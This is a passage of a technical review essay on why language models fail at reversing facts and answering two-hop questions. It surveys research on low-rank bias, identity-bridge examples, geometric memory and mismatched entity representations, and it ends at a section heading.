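A more recent account adds an untested prediction about reversal but doesn't explain the two curses together. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a model's knowledge as a directed graph, in which entities are points and facts are one-way arrows between them. They trained small transformers to write out paths through synthetic graphs with 1,000 points. The models became almost perfect, then got worse with further training. In one kind of graph, accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. The most common mistake was to jump to a point three steps away, as if there were a direct arrow to it.

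Dai and colleagues call this path compression. They suggest it happens because points that often appear in the same training path become linked even when they aren't neighbours. They apply the same idea to reversal. If the facts form a loop, a→b→c→a, a model may at first get from b to a only through c. Later in training, path compression may give it a direct link. On this reading, the reverse direction is hard to learn because the direct link forms late.

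This implies that when the training text contains an indirect route from B back to A, the reverse question should become easier late in training. Zhu and colleagues' theory doesn't predict this. Dai and colleagues don't report a reversal experiment that tests the prediction, but a researcher could run one by giving only some invented couples such a route, for example a passage that leads from Hay to a friend and from the friend to Russ. If the text contains only "Russ's spouse is Hay", there is no route back and nothing to compress, so the explanation is the same one-way link as in Zhu and colleagues' theory.

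The direction of the arrows can't explain why a model fails two-hop questions, because the arrows from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing form a valid path. Dai and colleagues' models also wrote down each point on the path, which is closer to chain of thought than to an immediate answer. Skipping a point counted as an error, but a shortcut from Russ to Showing would be the right answer to a two-hop question. Such shortcuts formed between points that appeared in the same training path, which fits Balesni and colleagues' success with facts that appeared in the same document.

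## If facts are stored as separate associations, why does some out-of-context reasoning succeed?

Some out-of-context reasoning succeeds because, when many facts follow the same pattern, gradient descent tends to store the pattern once instead of storing each fact separately. The model can then supply a missing fact that fits the pattern. Huang and colleagues prove this for a one-layer transformer, and two other papers use the theory to explain the reversal and two-hop curses and to repair them in small models with added examples. This is a better argument for a common cause than one-way updates alone, because it explains successes as well as failures. However, the repair for two-hop questions seems to give the model a direct link to the answer instead of teaching it to combine facts, which weakens the argument.

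### Learning that people in Paris speak French

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. Each person had one of five facts, such as a home city, and each fact went with one implication, such as a language. The models learned everyone's fact but only 20% of people's implications. For example, a model might learn that Ana lives in Paris, that Ana speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. The researchers then tested whether it predicted that Raul speaks French.

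In one version, the pairings of cities and languages matched the real world. In another, the team swapped the languages, so that people in Paris might speak Japanese. The other three pairings were arbitrary: countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with music.

The score is the mean rank of the right answer, where 0 is best, as in Feng and colleagues' test with the mayor of Tokyo. The options included the five facts as well as the five implications, so random guessing would average 4.5. A model that knew only that the answer was a colour, and guessed among the five colours, would average 2.

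| Model | City and language (true) | City and language (swapped) | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

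The models were almost perfect on the true pairing. On the false and arbitrary ones, 17 of the 20 mean ranks were below 2, so the models had usually learned which implication went with which fact. However, a rank of 1.84 is barely better than guessing a colour. Qwen's result on the swapped languages varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 2.33. Four people per pairing were enough for the models to learn it.

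Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary inferences hallucinations and conclude that one mechanism produces both useful generalisation and false beliefs. The term is a little harsh, because if everyone in the training data who lives in France and has a known programming language uses Java, it's reasonable to guess that the next French resident does too. The arbitrary pairings matter here because pretraining can't have taught the models those rules. The models learned the rule and the new person's fact in the same fine-tuning run and still combined them.

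### Two models with the same abilities

To explain this, the team studied a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP. It reads a person s and a relation r, and gives each possible answer a the score

f(a | s, r) = W(a, s) + W(a, r).

The relation's contribution is the same for every person. "Speaks" can raise the scores of all languages above those of all cities, but only W(a, s) can raise French above the other languages for Raul.

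There are two ways to train W. In the combined model, gradient descent adjusts the entries of W directly. In the factorised model, W is the product of an output matrix and a value matrix,

W = W_O W_Vᵀ,

and gradient descent adjusts those two, as it does in a real transformer. If the inner dimension is large enough, each model can represent every W that the other can, so they can compute exactly the same things.

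The two models learn different things, however. The team trained both on 80 people and 20 pairings, with the implication given for one person in four. Both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the factorised model got the missing implications right. It did so even with an inner dimension of only 4.

In the combined model, the entry for French and Raul changes only when the model trains on Raul. "Raul lives in Paris" raises Raul's score for Paris and lowers his scores for all the languages equally, so it doesn't raise French above the other languages. Huang and colleagues prove that, from a uniform starting point, this model never does better on the missing implications than guessing uniformly among all the implications.

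In the factorised model, each person s has a vector v_s, each answer a has a vector o_a, and W(a, s) = o_a · v_s. Training on Ana pulls the vectors for Paris and French towards hers, so those two vectors come to point in similar directions. Training on "Raul lives in Paris" then moves Raul's vector towards the Paris vector, and therefore towards the French vector.

### Why gradient descent prefers a shared pattern

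Many different matrices fit the training data, and gradient descent tends to reach one kind rather than another. This tendency is called its implicit bias. Once every right answer scores higher than the wrong ones, the model can always lower the cross-entropy loss further by scaling up its weights. The weights therefore keep growing, but their proportions approach those of the smallest weights that keep every right answer's score above every wrong one's by a fixed margin, say 1.

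What counts as small depends on which weights gradient descent adjusts. For the combined model it is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. For the factorised model it is the total size of the two factors, ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²), using the same norm for each. The lowest value this total can take for a given W is the nuclear norm:

‖W‖_* = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

The σs are the singular values of W. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each made of rows that are multiples of a single row. The singular values are the strengths of these patterns, and the number of patterns is the matrix's rank. Minimising the nuclear norm tends to produce a matrix with few patterns, so researchers call this a low-rank bias.

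Here is a small example, with Raul's score for French missing:

| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The nuclear norm of a two-by-two matrix is √(S + 2|D|), where S is the sum of the squared entries and D is the determinant. Here that is √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|).

| x | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
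| 1.5 | 2.29 | 2.50 |

The Frobenius norm is lowest when x is 0, which leaves Raul with no link to French. The nuclear norm is lowest when x is 1, because Raul's row is then the same as Ana's and one pattern covers both. Filling in a table's missing entries from the known ones is called matrix completion.

Real training sets margins between scores instead of fixing the entries, but the result is similar. Suppose that for each pairing the model learns the implication for m_train people and has to infer it for m_test others. Huang and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, the factorised solution puts the right implication ahead by at least

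min(√(m_train / m_test), 1),

while the combined solution doesn't put it ahead of the other implications at all. With 20% of people in the first group, the bound is √(1/4) = 0.5, half the margin that training requires for the facts it states. The bound depends only on the ratio and is above zero as soon as one person has both facts, which fits how few examples the larger models needed. Nothing in it depends on whether the pairing is true.

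The proof for the factorised model assumes that attention is fixed. The team also didn't measure nuclear norms in Llama or the other large models, so the theory fits those models' behaviour, but the mechanism it describes hasn't been shown to be the cause.

### What this means for theories that combine the matrices

Theorists often merge W_O and W_V into one matrix because this simplifies the proofs and doesn't affect what the model can compute. Huang and colleagues warn that merging them changes what the model learns. A proof that the merged model can't draw some inference may therefore not apply to transformers that keep the matrices separate.

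Zhu and colleagues' result on reversal survives when the matrices are separate, and the low-rank bias explains why. After training only on "Russ's spouse is Hay", the table looks like this:

| | Russ as the answer | Hay as the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Russ in the prompt | ? | 1 |
| Hay in the prompt | ? | ? |

Filling the gaps with zeros minimizes either norm. Nothing else in the training data uses Hay as a starting point, so there is no partial pattern to complete. On this account, gradient descent stores facts separately only when they share no pattern with other facts.

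### The same gap in all three tasks

The identity-bridge papers supply the missing part of the pattern with self-mapping examples such as "Hay is Hay", which don't state the answer. If we ignore the relation words, each task then becomes the Paris problem, a two-by-two table with three entries filled in:

| Task | Links in training | Missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | Ana→Paris, Ana→French, Raul→Paris | Raul→French |
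| Two-hop question | Hay→Hay, Hay→Showing, Russ→Hay | Russ→Showing |
| Reversal | Russ→Russ, Russ→Hay, Hay→Hay | Hay→Russ |

In each row, the nuclear norm is lowest when the missing link is as strong as the other three. Without "Hay is Hay", the two-hop table has two gaps, and its nuclear norm is 2 whether both gaps contain 0 or both contain 1, so the low-rank bias does not favor linking Russ to Showing.

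"Hay is Hay" contains no information about marriages or birthplaces. If it repairs both failures, the models already had the information they needed, and the failures came from how training arranged it.

### Self-mapping examples for two-hop questions

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (first appeared September 2025) tests this with small transformers trained from scratch. In the main experiments, the models trained only on single facts and B→B examples, not on two-hop questions. With only one kind of first-hop relation, 12-layer models in the style of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma answered almost every two-hop question correctly. Wang and colleagues' grokked model, by contrast, failed on facts that had never been a second hop in training.

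The researchers also prove this contrast for a one-layer model with one relation per hop. The right answer always scores highest if there are enough entities and the training data include the self-mappings, but never does without the self-mappings.

But the one-layer model uses what the researchers call a shortcut. It adds together separate scores for "Russ", the first relation and the second relation, instead of looking up Hay and then Hay's birthplace. The self-mapping examples lead it to form a direct link from Russ to Showing, and the second relation only raises the scores of cities.

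The shortcut should be less accurate when people have several relations. If Russ has a spouse from the town of Showing and a friend from another town, the model links Russ directly to both places. The word "spouse" changes a given town's score by the same amount for every subject, which in general isn't enough to pick the right town for everyone. As the researchers raised the number of first-hop relations from one to nine, the accuracy of the standard GPT-2 model fell in step with that of the one-layer model. They take this as a sign that GPT-2 relies on the same shortcut, although it has enough layers for two lookups.

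They also removed or corrupted some of the self-mapping examples, and accuracy closely followed the share left intact. The models therefore needed a separate example for each bridge entity, and hadn't learned a general rule that an entity is the same whether it appears as an answer or as a subject. Similarly, Karmim and colleagues' models could combine facts only about people who had appeared in two-hop text.

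Stronger weight decay or much smaller initial weights restored much of the accuracy with many relations. In those models, the hidden state for a phrase like "Russ's spouse" moved closer to the hidden state for "Hay" from layer to layer, and accuracy rose as the two came together during training. That looks more like real composition, because a second lookup that works for "Hay" would then also work for "Russ's spouse". However, the evidence is thin because it comes mainly from two-dimensional plots of a few examples.

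For pretrained models, the researchers argue that ordinary text supplies something like the self-mappings, because models learn to repeat words. They fine-tuned such models on single facts and tested them with a prompt that left out the bridge, in effect "the novel was born in the city of" instead of "the novel's author was born in the city of". Fine-tuning that enabled a model to answer the two-hop question also made the right city more likely after the faulty prompt. The researchers infer that the model had linked the novel directly to the city. However, novels aren't born anywhere, so a model could also interpret the faulty prompt as being about the author. A model that composes the facts properly would then give the same result.

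### Self-mapping examples for reversal

In February 2026, Ma and colleagues applied the idea to the reversal curse. They trained a one-layer transformer on ten pairs in one direction. When training also included self-mapping examples for every entity, the model answered all ten reverse questions; without them, it performed like an untrained model.

The team set the toy model's vector for the reverse relation to the exact negative of its vector for the forward relation, so the model didn't have to learn that "wife" undoes "husband". They justify this by pointing out that relations such as "king" to "queen" follow regular directions in learned word vectors, so the assumption may be a fair description of a pretrained model.

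They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 couples, made by pairing ordinary names at random. After training only on the forward facts, the model got no reverse questions right. Adding plain self-mappings, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", didn't help. The model learned to repeat the name in the question, answering "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife, and did so about 60% of the time by the end of training.

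Rewording the examples made the difference. For a couple called Alice and Bob, the training data contained:

- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times.
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice."
- "The name of Bob is Bob."

The model now named Bob's wife correctly about half the time, and it did about as well with parents and children. With the new wording, reversal matches the Paris problem more closely. "Alice's husband" corresponds to Ana and has both a name and a wife, while "Bob" corresponds to Raul and has only a name. No training sentence contains both Bob and the statement that his wife is Alice.

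Accuracy depended heavily on name length and weight decay. It was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. Weight decay also favours a low nuclear norm. Raising weight decay from 0.15 to 0.30 increased accuracy from 12% to 55%, but at 0.45 accuracy fell to 33%. The team chose the training settings that worked best and kept each couple's sentences in the same batch, so the 50% is close to a best case for this method on this model.

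### A repair or a shortcut?

The two identity-bridge papers provide the closest theoretical link yet found between the reversal and two-hop curses. They use one bias of gradient descent to predict when a model will infer an implication, explain why it fails at both reversal and two-hop questions, and predict what kind of example will help.

The direct link is a shortcut for two-hop questions but not for reversal. Reversal has no intermediate step to skip, and a link from Hay to Russ is exactly what the model lacked. In a two-hop question, a link from Russ to Showing gives the right answer without composition, but it becomes unreliable when Russ has other relations. The same bias may therefore supply a missing link in both cases but properly solve only reversal. Even for reversal, Ma and colleagues tested one pair of inverse relations at a time, so we don't know whether their method would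 work if Bob were also somebody's father and somebody's employer.

It's also debatable how much of the reversal the successful examples already state. Examples such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" state, for each couple, that one relation undoes the other. The model still has to infer that this applies to Bob, but it can do so by replacing "Alice's husband" with "Bob", without applying a general rule about inverses.

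The Llama experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining already provides the self-mappings. A pretrained Llama model can repeat a common first name, yet it reversed nothing after forward training alone. Being able to copy a name must therefore be different from having the self-mapping that the theory needs, at least for reversal. A stronger test of a common cause, which neither team ran, would train one model on a single set of self-mapping examples and measure both reversal and two-hop accuracy.

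### Structure that no training example states

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, give separate evidence that weights can hold more than a list of facts. They trained transformers on star-shaped graphs, with many arms of equal length running out from a central point. The models learned each link between neighbouring points in both directions. For 75% of the arms, they also learned to name the point next to the centre on that arm when given the point at its tip.

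The researchers then asked the same question about the other arms, where the models had seen only single links. To answer, a model that stores links separately would have to follow a chain of up to ten links without writing anything down. On graphs of up to 50,000 points, the models did far better than chance and in some cases reached 100% accuracy.

That would be very hard to learn by chaining lookups, because training on the final answer gives no feedback on the intermediate steps. The model failed when the researchers froze the vectors for the points, so that it could store links only as lookups. When they let the vectors change, those for points on the same arm became more similar. The model could then find the first point in a single step, by choosing the neighbour of the centre that was most similar to the tip. The same clustering appeared when the models trained only on single links.

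The two kinds of memory correspond to two ways of scoring a point v after a point u. Writing Φ(u) for the vector of u,

separate associations: Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), with the vectors almost at right angles to each other;

geometric memory: Φ(u) · Φ(v), with vectors that reflect positions in the graph.

The first is the bilinear model from Zhu and colleagues' theorems. The second can give a high score to two points that never appeared together.

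It isn't obvious why training should lead to geometric storage. Noroozizadeh and colleagues show that their models had room to store the links separately. On small graphs, gradient descent found that solution in about two steps, whereas the geometric one took about 100. The geometric solution also doesn't save much space, since separate storage of a sparse graph is at most twice as complex. In a very simple two-layer model, they found that training keeps the strongest patterns in the table of links and filters out the weaker ones. Those strong patterns also dominate the table of routes that are many links long, so they carry information about distant points. It isn't yet known why deeper models do something similar.

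The nuclear-norm theory doesn't directly answer this question. In the Paris problem, the bias fills in missing entries, but a model trained on every link in a graph has none to fill. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say a related effect might still operate, because training doesn't determine the exact scores.

They also offer a different explanation of why "Hay is Hay" helps with two-hop questions. If neighbouring points have similar vectors, each point also gets a high score as its own successor. If no point follows itself in the training data, training penalises that score, and the model can compensate by adding directions in which neighbours are far apart. Examples that link each point to itself remove the penalty, and in these experiments those added directions then usually disappeared.

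If a language model stored facts purely in this geometric form, it wouldn't have the reversal curse, because Φ(u) · Φ(v) equals Φ(v) · Φ(u). In small graphs, the geometry appeared without training on the reverse links. But in the large star graphs, the models had to train on both directions of every link before they could answer the questions. So geometric memory doesn't remove the need to train in both directions, at least in large graphs.

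The experiments trained models from scratch on symbols, and every link was of the same kind. But facts in language involve many kinds of relation, and placing Russ near Showing doesn't record whether he or his spouse was born there. The researchers also note that separate associations are enough to explain how models handle unconnected facts. Most of the invented facts in the experiments on the two curses come in isolated pairs and trios, whereas facts about a famous person like Marie Curie are densely connected.

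## Do models store an entity one way as an answer and another way as a subject?

They do to some extent. A model's hidden state when it works out an entity as an answer differs from its hidden state when it reads the entity's name. In pretrained models, reducing this difference makes two-hop questions much easier. The difference, called role inconsistency, could in principle cause both the reversal curse and the two-hop curse. But the evidence about reversal comes only from small models trained from scratch, and the two most detailed studies of two-hop questions disagree about which of the two lookups fails.

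### Two jobs for one entity

Suppose Russ's spouse is Hay. To say where Russ's spouse was born, a model has to use Hay first as the answer to one lookup and then as the subject of another. In *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues suggest that these two uses need different hidden states. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" rewards any state that makes the model output "Hay". The loss doesn't depend on whether a later layer could use that state to look up a birthplace. The model learns the birthplace from other sentences, where it reads "Hay" as input, so the second lookup may work only with the state produced by reading the name.

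The team offers this as speculation, and one of their results limits it. When the first fact was invented and the second was real, the models scored about 20%. They should have scored at chance if an answer learned in fine-tuning could never serve as a subject.

Wang and Sun (2025), who both worked on the earlier study of grokked transformers, propose the same split as a cause of the reversal curse in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* They argue that a transformer represents an entity in its lower layers when reading it as a subject and in its upper layers when predicting it as an object, and doesn't learn to treat the two representations as one entity. They connect this to the binding problem, a long-standing question in neuroscience and AI about how a network joins scattered information about one thing.

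Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has two vectors for every name, one for when the name is a subject and one for when it is an answer. This one split could lead to both the reversal curse and the two-hop curse.

| | Subject vectors involved | Answer vectors involved |
|---|---|---|
| Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" | Russ | Hay |
| Training on "Hay was born in Showing" | Hay | Showing |
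| "Whose spouse is Hay?" | Hay | Russ |
| "Where was Russ's spouse born?" | Russ, then Hay | Hay, then Showing |

Training on the sentence about the marriage adjusts neither of the vectors that the reverse question needs. Training has adjusted every vector that the two-hop question needs, but the model has to get from Hay's answer vector to Hay's subject vector, and no training sentence connects them. If each name had only one vector, the two-hop gap would close. The model could also answer the reverse question, provided it had learned from other couples how the relation inverts.

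### Reversal with one vector per entity

Wang and Sun tested whether transformers can reverse facts under those conditions. Instead of using names, they represented each entity and each relation as a single symbol with its own trainable vector. The facts used six pairs of inverse relations, such as "wife" and "husband", and each question had one right answer. For five eighths of the entities, they trained GPT-2-style models on both directions of every fact. For the rest, they trained the models on one direction, chosen at random, and tested them on the other.

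The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a right answer ranked first, 1/2 for one ranked second, and so on. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98. With 50,000 entities in the two-direction group, the score was about 0.95 whether the model had 1 layer or 18. These scores are best cases, because the researchers trained for 3 million steps and reported the highest test score from any checkpoint.

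So ordinary next-item prediction can train a transformer to reverse facts, even though Zhu and colleagues proved that it fails when the vectors are fixed and unrelated. Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer models still failed to reverse facts, although they also had one token per entity in most experiments. But those models trained on only 140 pairs in both directions, while Wang and Sun's smallest experiment had 2,500 entities with facts in both directions. Wang and Sun's loss also scored predictions against the entities' own vectors. Neither paper shows which of these differences mattered.

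### What changes when entities have names

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Standard language models scored 0.0% on reversal, whatever their depth and whether or not they used the same token vectors for input and output. Sharing token vectors probably doesn't help because neither token alone identifies the entity, so the model must still build a representation of the whole name.

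This total failure may depend on the training data. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* trained models from scratch on synthetic networks of relations, and some of them could reverse facts. In models without the bilinear structure, changing one fact also left related facts inconsistent with it.

Wang and Sun changed what their models predict in order to bring the two forms of an entity together. They used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA model predicts an internal representation instead of the raw data. In Wang and Sun's version, the lower layers turn each name into a vector. The upper layers take the vectors for "Russ" and "spouse" and predict the vector that the lower layers produce for "Hay". The loss is low when the prediction is closer to Hay's vector than to the vectors of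 other names in the same batch.

Models of this design could reverse facts, but deeper ones did worse. The table gives average scores over three runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Lower layers | As many upper layers | Three times as many | Six times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.594 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.565 | 0.402 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.371 | 0.230 |

The improvement from 0.0% is large, but it doesn't establish that role inconsistency is the cause. In ordinary training, the sentence about Russ's marriage links Russ to the token "Hay" as an output, whereas the new loss links Russ to the vector from which the reverse question will start. Because the redesign changes which link each example strengthens, the theory of one-way updates would also predict an improvement. The two explanations may describe the same defect, with one-way updates describing it in terms of weights and role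 inconsistency in terms of hidden states.

### When learning about one name disturbs another

Wang and Sun attribute the decline with depth to a second problem, entanglement. Two people with similar names partly activate the same units, so what the model learns about one also shifts its representation of the other.

Consider the last MLP in the lower layers, and two names in the same training step. Ignoring some smaller terms, the MLP produces their vectors a and b by adding up shared vectors vᵢ:

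a = Σ αᵢvᵢ  and  b = Σ βᵢvᵢ

The numbers αᵢ and βᵢ measure how strongly each name activates unit i. Let g_a and g_b be the gradients of the loss with respect to a and b. To lower the loss, a should move in the direction −g_a. But gradient descent can't change a directly. It can only change the shared vectors, whose gradients mix the two names:

∂L/∂vᵢ = αᵢg_a + βᵢg_b

A step of size η changes each vᵢ by −η times this amount. If the activations stay the same, the change in a is

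Δa = Σ αᵢΔvᵢ = −η‖α‖²g_a − η(α · β)g_b.

The first term moves a in the right direction. The second is the entanglement term, which pushes a in the direction meant for b, and it is zero only when α · β is zero. If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), for example, then ‖α‖² = 2 and α · β = 1, so

Δa = −η(2g_a + g_b).

If *a* and *b* share even one unit, the correction for *b* affects *a* half as strongly as the correction for *a* does. Later layers can add further distortion, which would explain why deeper models did worse.

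Overlap can also help. It probably helped OLMo apply a new fact about Tokyo to the Senso-ji question, where the overlap comes from meaning. But two people who share a surname overlap for a reason unrelated to the facts about them. Wang and Sun make a similar distinction, saying that shared structure often helps store and retrieve facts but shouldn't disrupt learning.

Their experiments support this account. When 20 entities shared each token instead of 10, deeper models' scores fell almost to zero. Widening the models from 768 to 1,280 dimensions helped only a little. Replacing the last lower MLP with a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units respond to each name, helped much more. The memory layer had nearly the same number of effective parameters as the wider ordinary layers, so extra capacity can't explain the gain.

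Memory layers did not help models that still predicted tokens. Separating the names therefore helps only once the model predicts in the same form that it reads, which suggests that entanglement is the lesser of the two problems. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their design requires knowing where in the model each entity's representation appears. It also assumes that every name belongs to exactly one entity, so synonyms would cause trouble.

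### From reversal to longer inferences

A model that can reverse facts can also chain them together during training. Suppose the training text contains "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z". When the model trains on the third sentence, it can look up 5 and 3, add them, and learn that 8 leads to Z. To answer "What does Z equal?", it has to use that link backwards, from Z to 8. If it can, it has a stored value for Z, which it can use when it trains on a sentence that adds Z to something else. Wang and Sun call this parametric forward-chaining.

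Their design, with memory layers, reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.718 on single deductions of this kind, while standard transformers failed. They then set problems containing roughly 400 to 6,500 facts, in which the unknown value was three steps from any known value. Their small model outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in the prompt and could reason at length. The comparison favors the small model because it had trained on the same kind of addition, which always used one of two fixed numbers. The test also had only 20 problems of each size.

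Still, making the two forms of an entity agree enabled both reversal and multi-step inference, which is some evidence for a shared cause. The evidence is limited because each step in this task depends on a reversal. Wang and Sun didn't test multi-step questions that involve no reversal, such as where Russ's spouse was born.

### How fine-tuned models represent the bridge

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, a single-author preprint by Zhiyun Shi, looks for the mismatch in pretrained models. Shi taught the models false facts about real entities, for example that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, and then asked for the official language of the country where she holds citizenship. In every case, the model had already learned the second fact needed for the answer, such as Latvia's official language.

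After ordinary fine-tuning, the models could state the new facts 97–100% of the time. But Qwen2.5 7B answered "Latvia" when asked for Lipnitskaya's official language. The models also named the bridge entity in 25–56% of their errors on such questions, depending on the model and the training method.

To find out where the second lookup needs the bridge, Shi recorded an unmodified model's hidden state as it read a neutral sentence such as "This is about Latvia". Shi then inserted that state into a two-hop prompt at the last token of the phrase describing the bridge, one layer at a time. On questions about real facts, this raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Writing the entity's name in the prompt gave 22–34%, so inserting the state produced most of the same improvement. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, the insertion worked best in layers 2 to 10 and failed in the late layers.

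Shi also blocked attention to the bridge from a chosen layer upwards. Blocking it from layer 24 preserved 99% of Qwen2.5's correct answers, compared with 86% from layer 22, so the second lookup seems to stop using the bridge at about layer 24. Blocking it from the early layers upwards removed only 40–48% of the three models' correct answers, so many correct answers must have come from elsewhere in the prompt or from a direct association.

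The next measurement compares the bridge's hidden state h in a test question with the unmodified model's state e on reading the new entity:

distance = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

These are the results for Qwen2.5 at layer 24, with the median distance over the 154 questions for which Shi recorded hidden states:

| Model | Median distance from new entity | Questions where the bridge is closer to the new entity than to the old |
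|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.70 | 23% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 0.79 | 38% |
| With Shi's added loss | 0.16 | 100% |

So even when a model outputs "Latvia" if asked for Lipnitskaya's country, its state is usually still closer to her old country when a second lookup depends on that country. To test whether this causes the errors, Shi replaced the bridge's state with the correct one and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55% in Qwen2.5 models trained with a range of existing methods. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This is strong evidence that the second lookup works but receives the wrong input from the first.

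### Training the bridge to match

Shi's remedy adds two terms to the loss:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss. L_read is the distance defined above, measured at the end of a phrase such as "Yulia Lipnitskaya's country of citizenship", at the layer where the second lookup finishes using the bridge. L_keep penalises any change in the same phrase for three other people, so that the model doesn't learn that they are Latvian too. The weight w is 3. Training includes no two-hop questions.

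The table shows accuracy on 213 two-hop questions without chain of thought. The first row uses the models' original facts, before any fine-tuning.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| New facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| New facts, with the added loss | 71% | 62% | 63% |

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* counts an answer as right if the correct name appears anywhere in a short output. Under a stricter rule, which rejects answers that also name the bridge or the old answer, Qwen2.5's scores fall to 35%, 15% and 50%, in the same order. About three quarters of the questions described the bridge in words that the training phrases didn't use, and the model did just as well on those questions.

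The effect of L_read depends on its target. With everything else unchanged, accuracy was 22–23% when the target was the vector that makes a model output the name, and 25–27% when it was the vector for the name as an input token. These two targets resemble those of the two extra losses that Balesni and colleagues tried, which would help explain why those losses failed.

Shi also tested another target, the state of a model that had just read a name and was about to repeat it. The model would output the name 99–100% of the time, yet this state worked almost as well as the original target, with 67% accuracy in Qwen2.5. A single state can therefore serve as both an answer and a subject, which complicates the idea that the two have separate forms. Fine-tuning seems to lack the information that comes from reading the name, and a state can predict a word without containing that information.

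The mismatch also varies from fact to fact. Shi fitted a linear map from bridge states to reading states on half of a set of authors, but it didn't help with the other half. If the two states differed in the same regular way for every author, the map should have helped with both halves. Models in the identity-bridge experiments also needed a separate example for each entity.

Other training methods provide a partial check. AlphaEdit, which writes a new fact into the early MLP layers, has no term for the bridge. It still moved the bridge's state towards the new entity, and it scored 53% on the same questions with Qwen2.5. Across 18 training variants, accuracy had a 0.95 correlation with the bridge's similarity to the new entity. Several variants were Shi's own method with a different weight or target, so they are not 18 independent tests.

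### Two invented facts remain untested

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* says its method lifts the two-hop curse on the version of Balesni and colleagues' benchmark that links invented people to real entities. On that version's 1,380 questions, Llama 3 8B scored 8% before learning the facts, 17% after ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with the added loss. It scored 67% when the question named the real entity.

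That is a substantial gain, but models already had some success with this kind of chain. They failed completely when both facts were invented, as with Russ, Hay and Showing, a case Shi didn't test. Shi's closest test changed both facts in a chain of real entities. The three models answered 85–89% of those questions correctly, but the final answer was a name that fine-tuning had just taught them to say. Ordinary fine-tuning already succeeds on 81–89% of questions with such answers, and Shi doesn't count them as examples of the curse.

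### Upper layers that only produce answers

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds a different fault. It repeats Wang and colleagues' grokking experiment, but also tests chains that mix practised facts with facts the model had seen only on their own. In the table, "practised" means the fact also appeared in two-hop training examples. The last column shows the paper's proposed remedy.

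| First fact | Second fact | Standard training | Looped training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Only seen alone | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Only seen alone | Almost 0% | 97% |
| Only seen alone | Only seen alone | Almost 0% | 84% |

Only the second fact determines whether the model succeeds, so the model must be finding the bridge entity. The failures come from how the upper layers handle single facts in training. When the model trains on "Hay was born in Showing", the lower layers already retrieve Showing, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. The upper layers are therefore never trained to look up a birthplace from Hay, but a two-hop question requires them to, because the lower layers are used to find Hay. This adds a mechanism to Wang and colleagues' earlier conclusion that the upper layers hold no copy of such facts.

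Two measurements support it. For single facts, a simple linear map predicted the final hidden state almost perfectly from the state at layer 5, so the later layers did little more than re-encode that state. The map worked much less well for two-hop questions. In the second measurement, blocking attention to the entity in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected single-fact accuracy but reduced two-hop accuracy almost to zero.

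They then trained the upper layers directly on the facts that the model had seen only on their own, using the hidden states for the entity and the relation as input instead of words. Accuracy on the questions the model had been getting wrong rose substantially, although this training contained no two-hop examples.

The looped model gets the same benefit by design. Its upper four layers share their weights with its lower four, so every input passes through the same layers twice. What the model learns about Hay's birthplace is therefore available in both passes, as long as the first pass produces Hay in a form the second can use. Training seems to produce such a form. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's state at layer 5 and its state as an input at layer 1 was 0.00 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one. An 8-layer looped model reached only about 60% when neither fact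 was practised, and deeper looped models did better. On real facts from Wikidata, looped models scored 62–66% on that test.

The standard model correctly answered every question that combined two practised facts, even though its answer form and its input form of an entity had nothing measurable in common (0.00). A mismatch between the two forms therefore doesn't prevent composition if the upper layers have learned to use the answer form.

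### Do these studies measure the same split?

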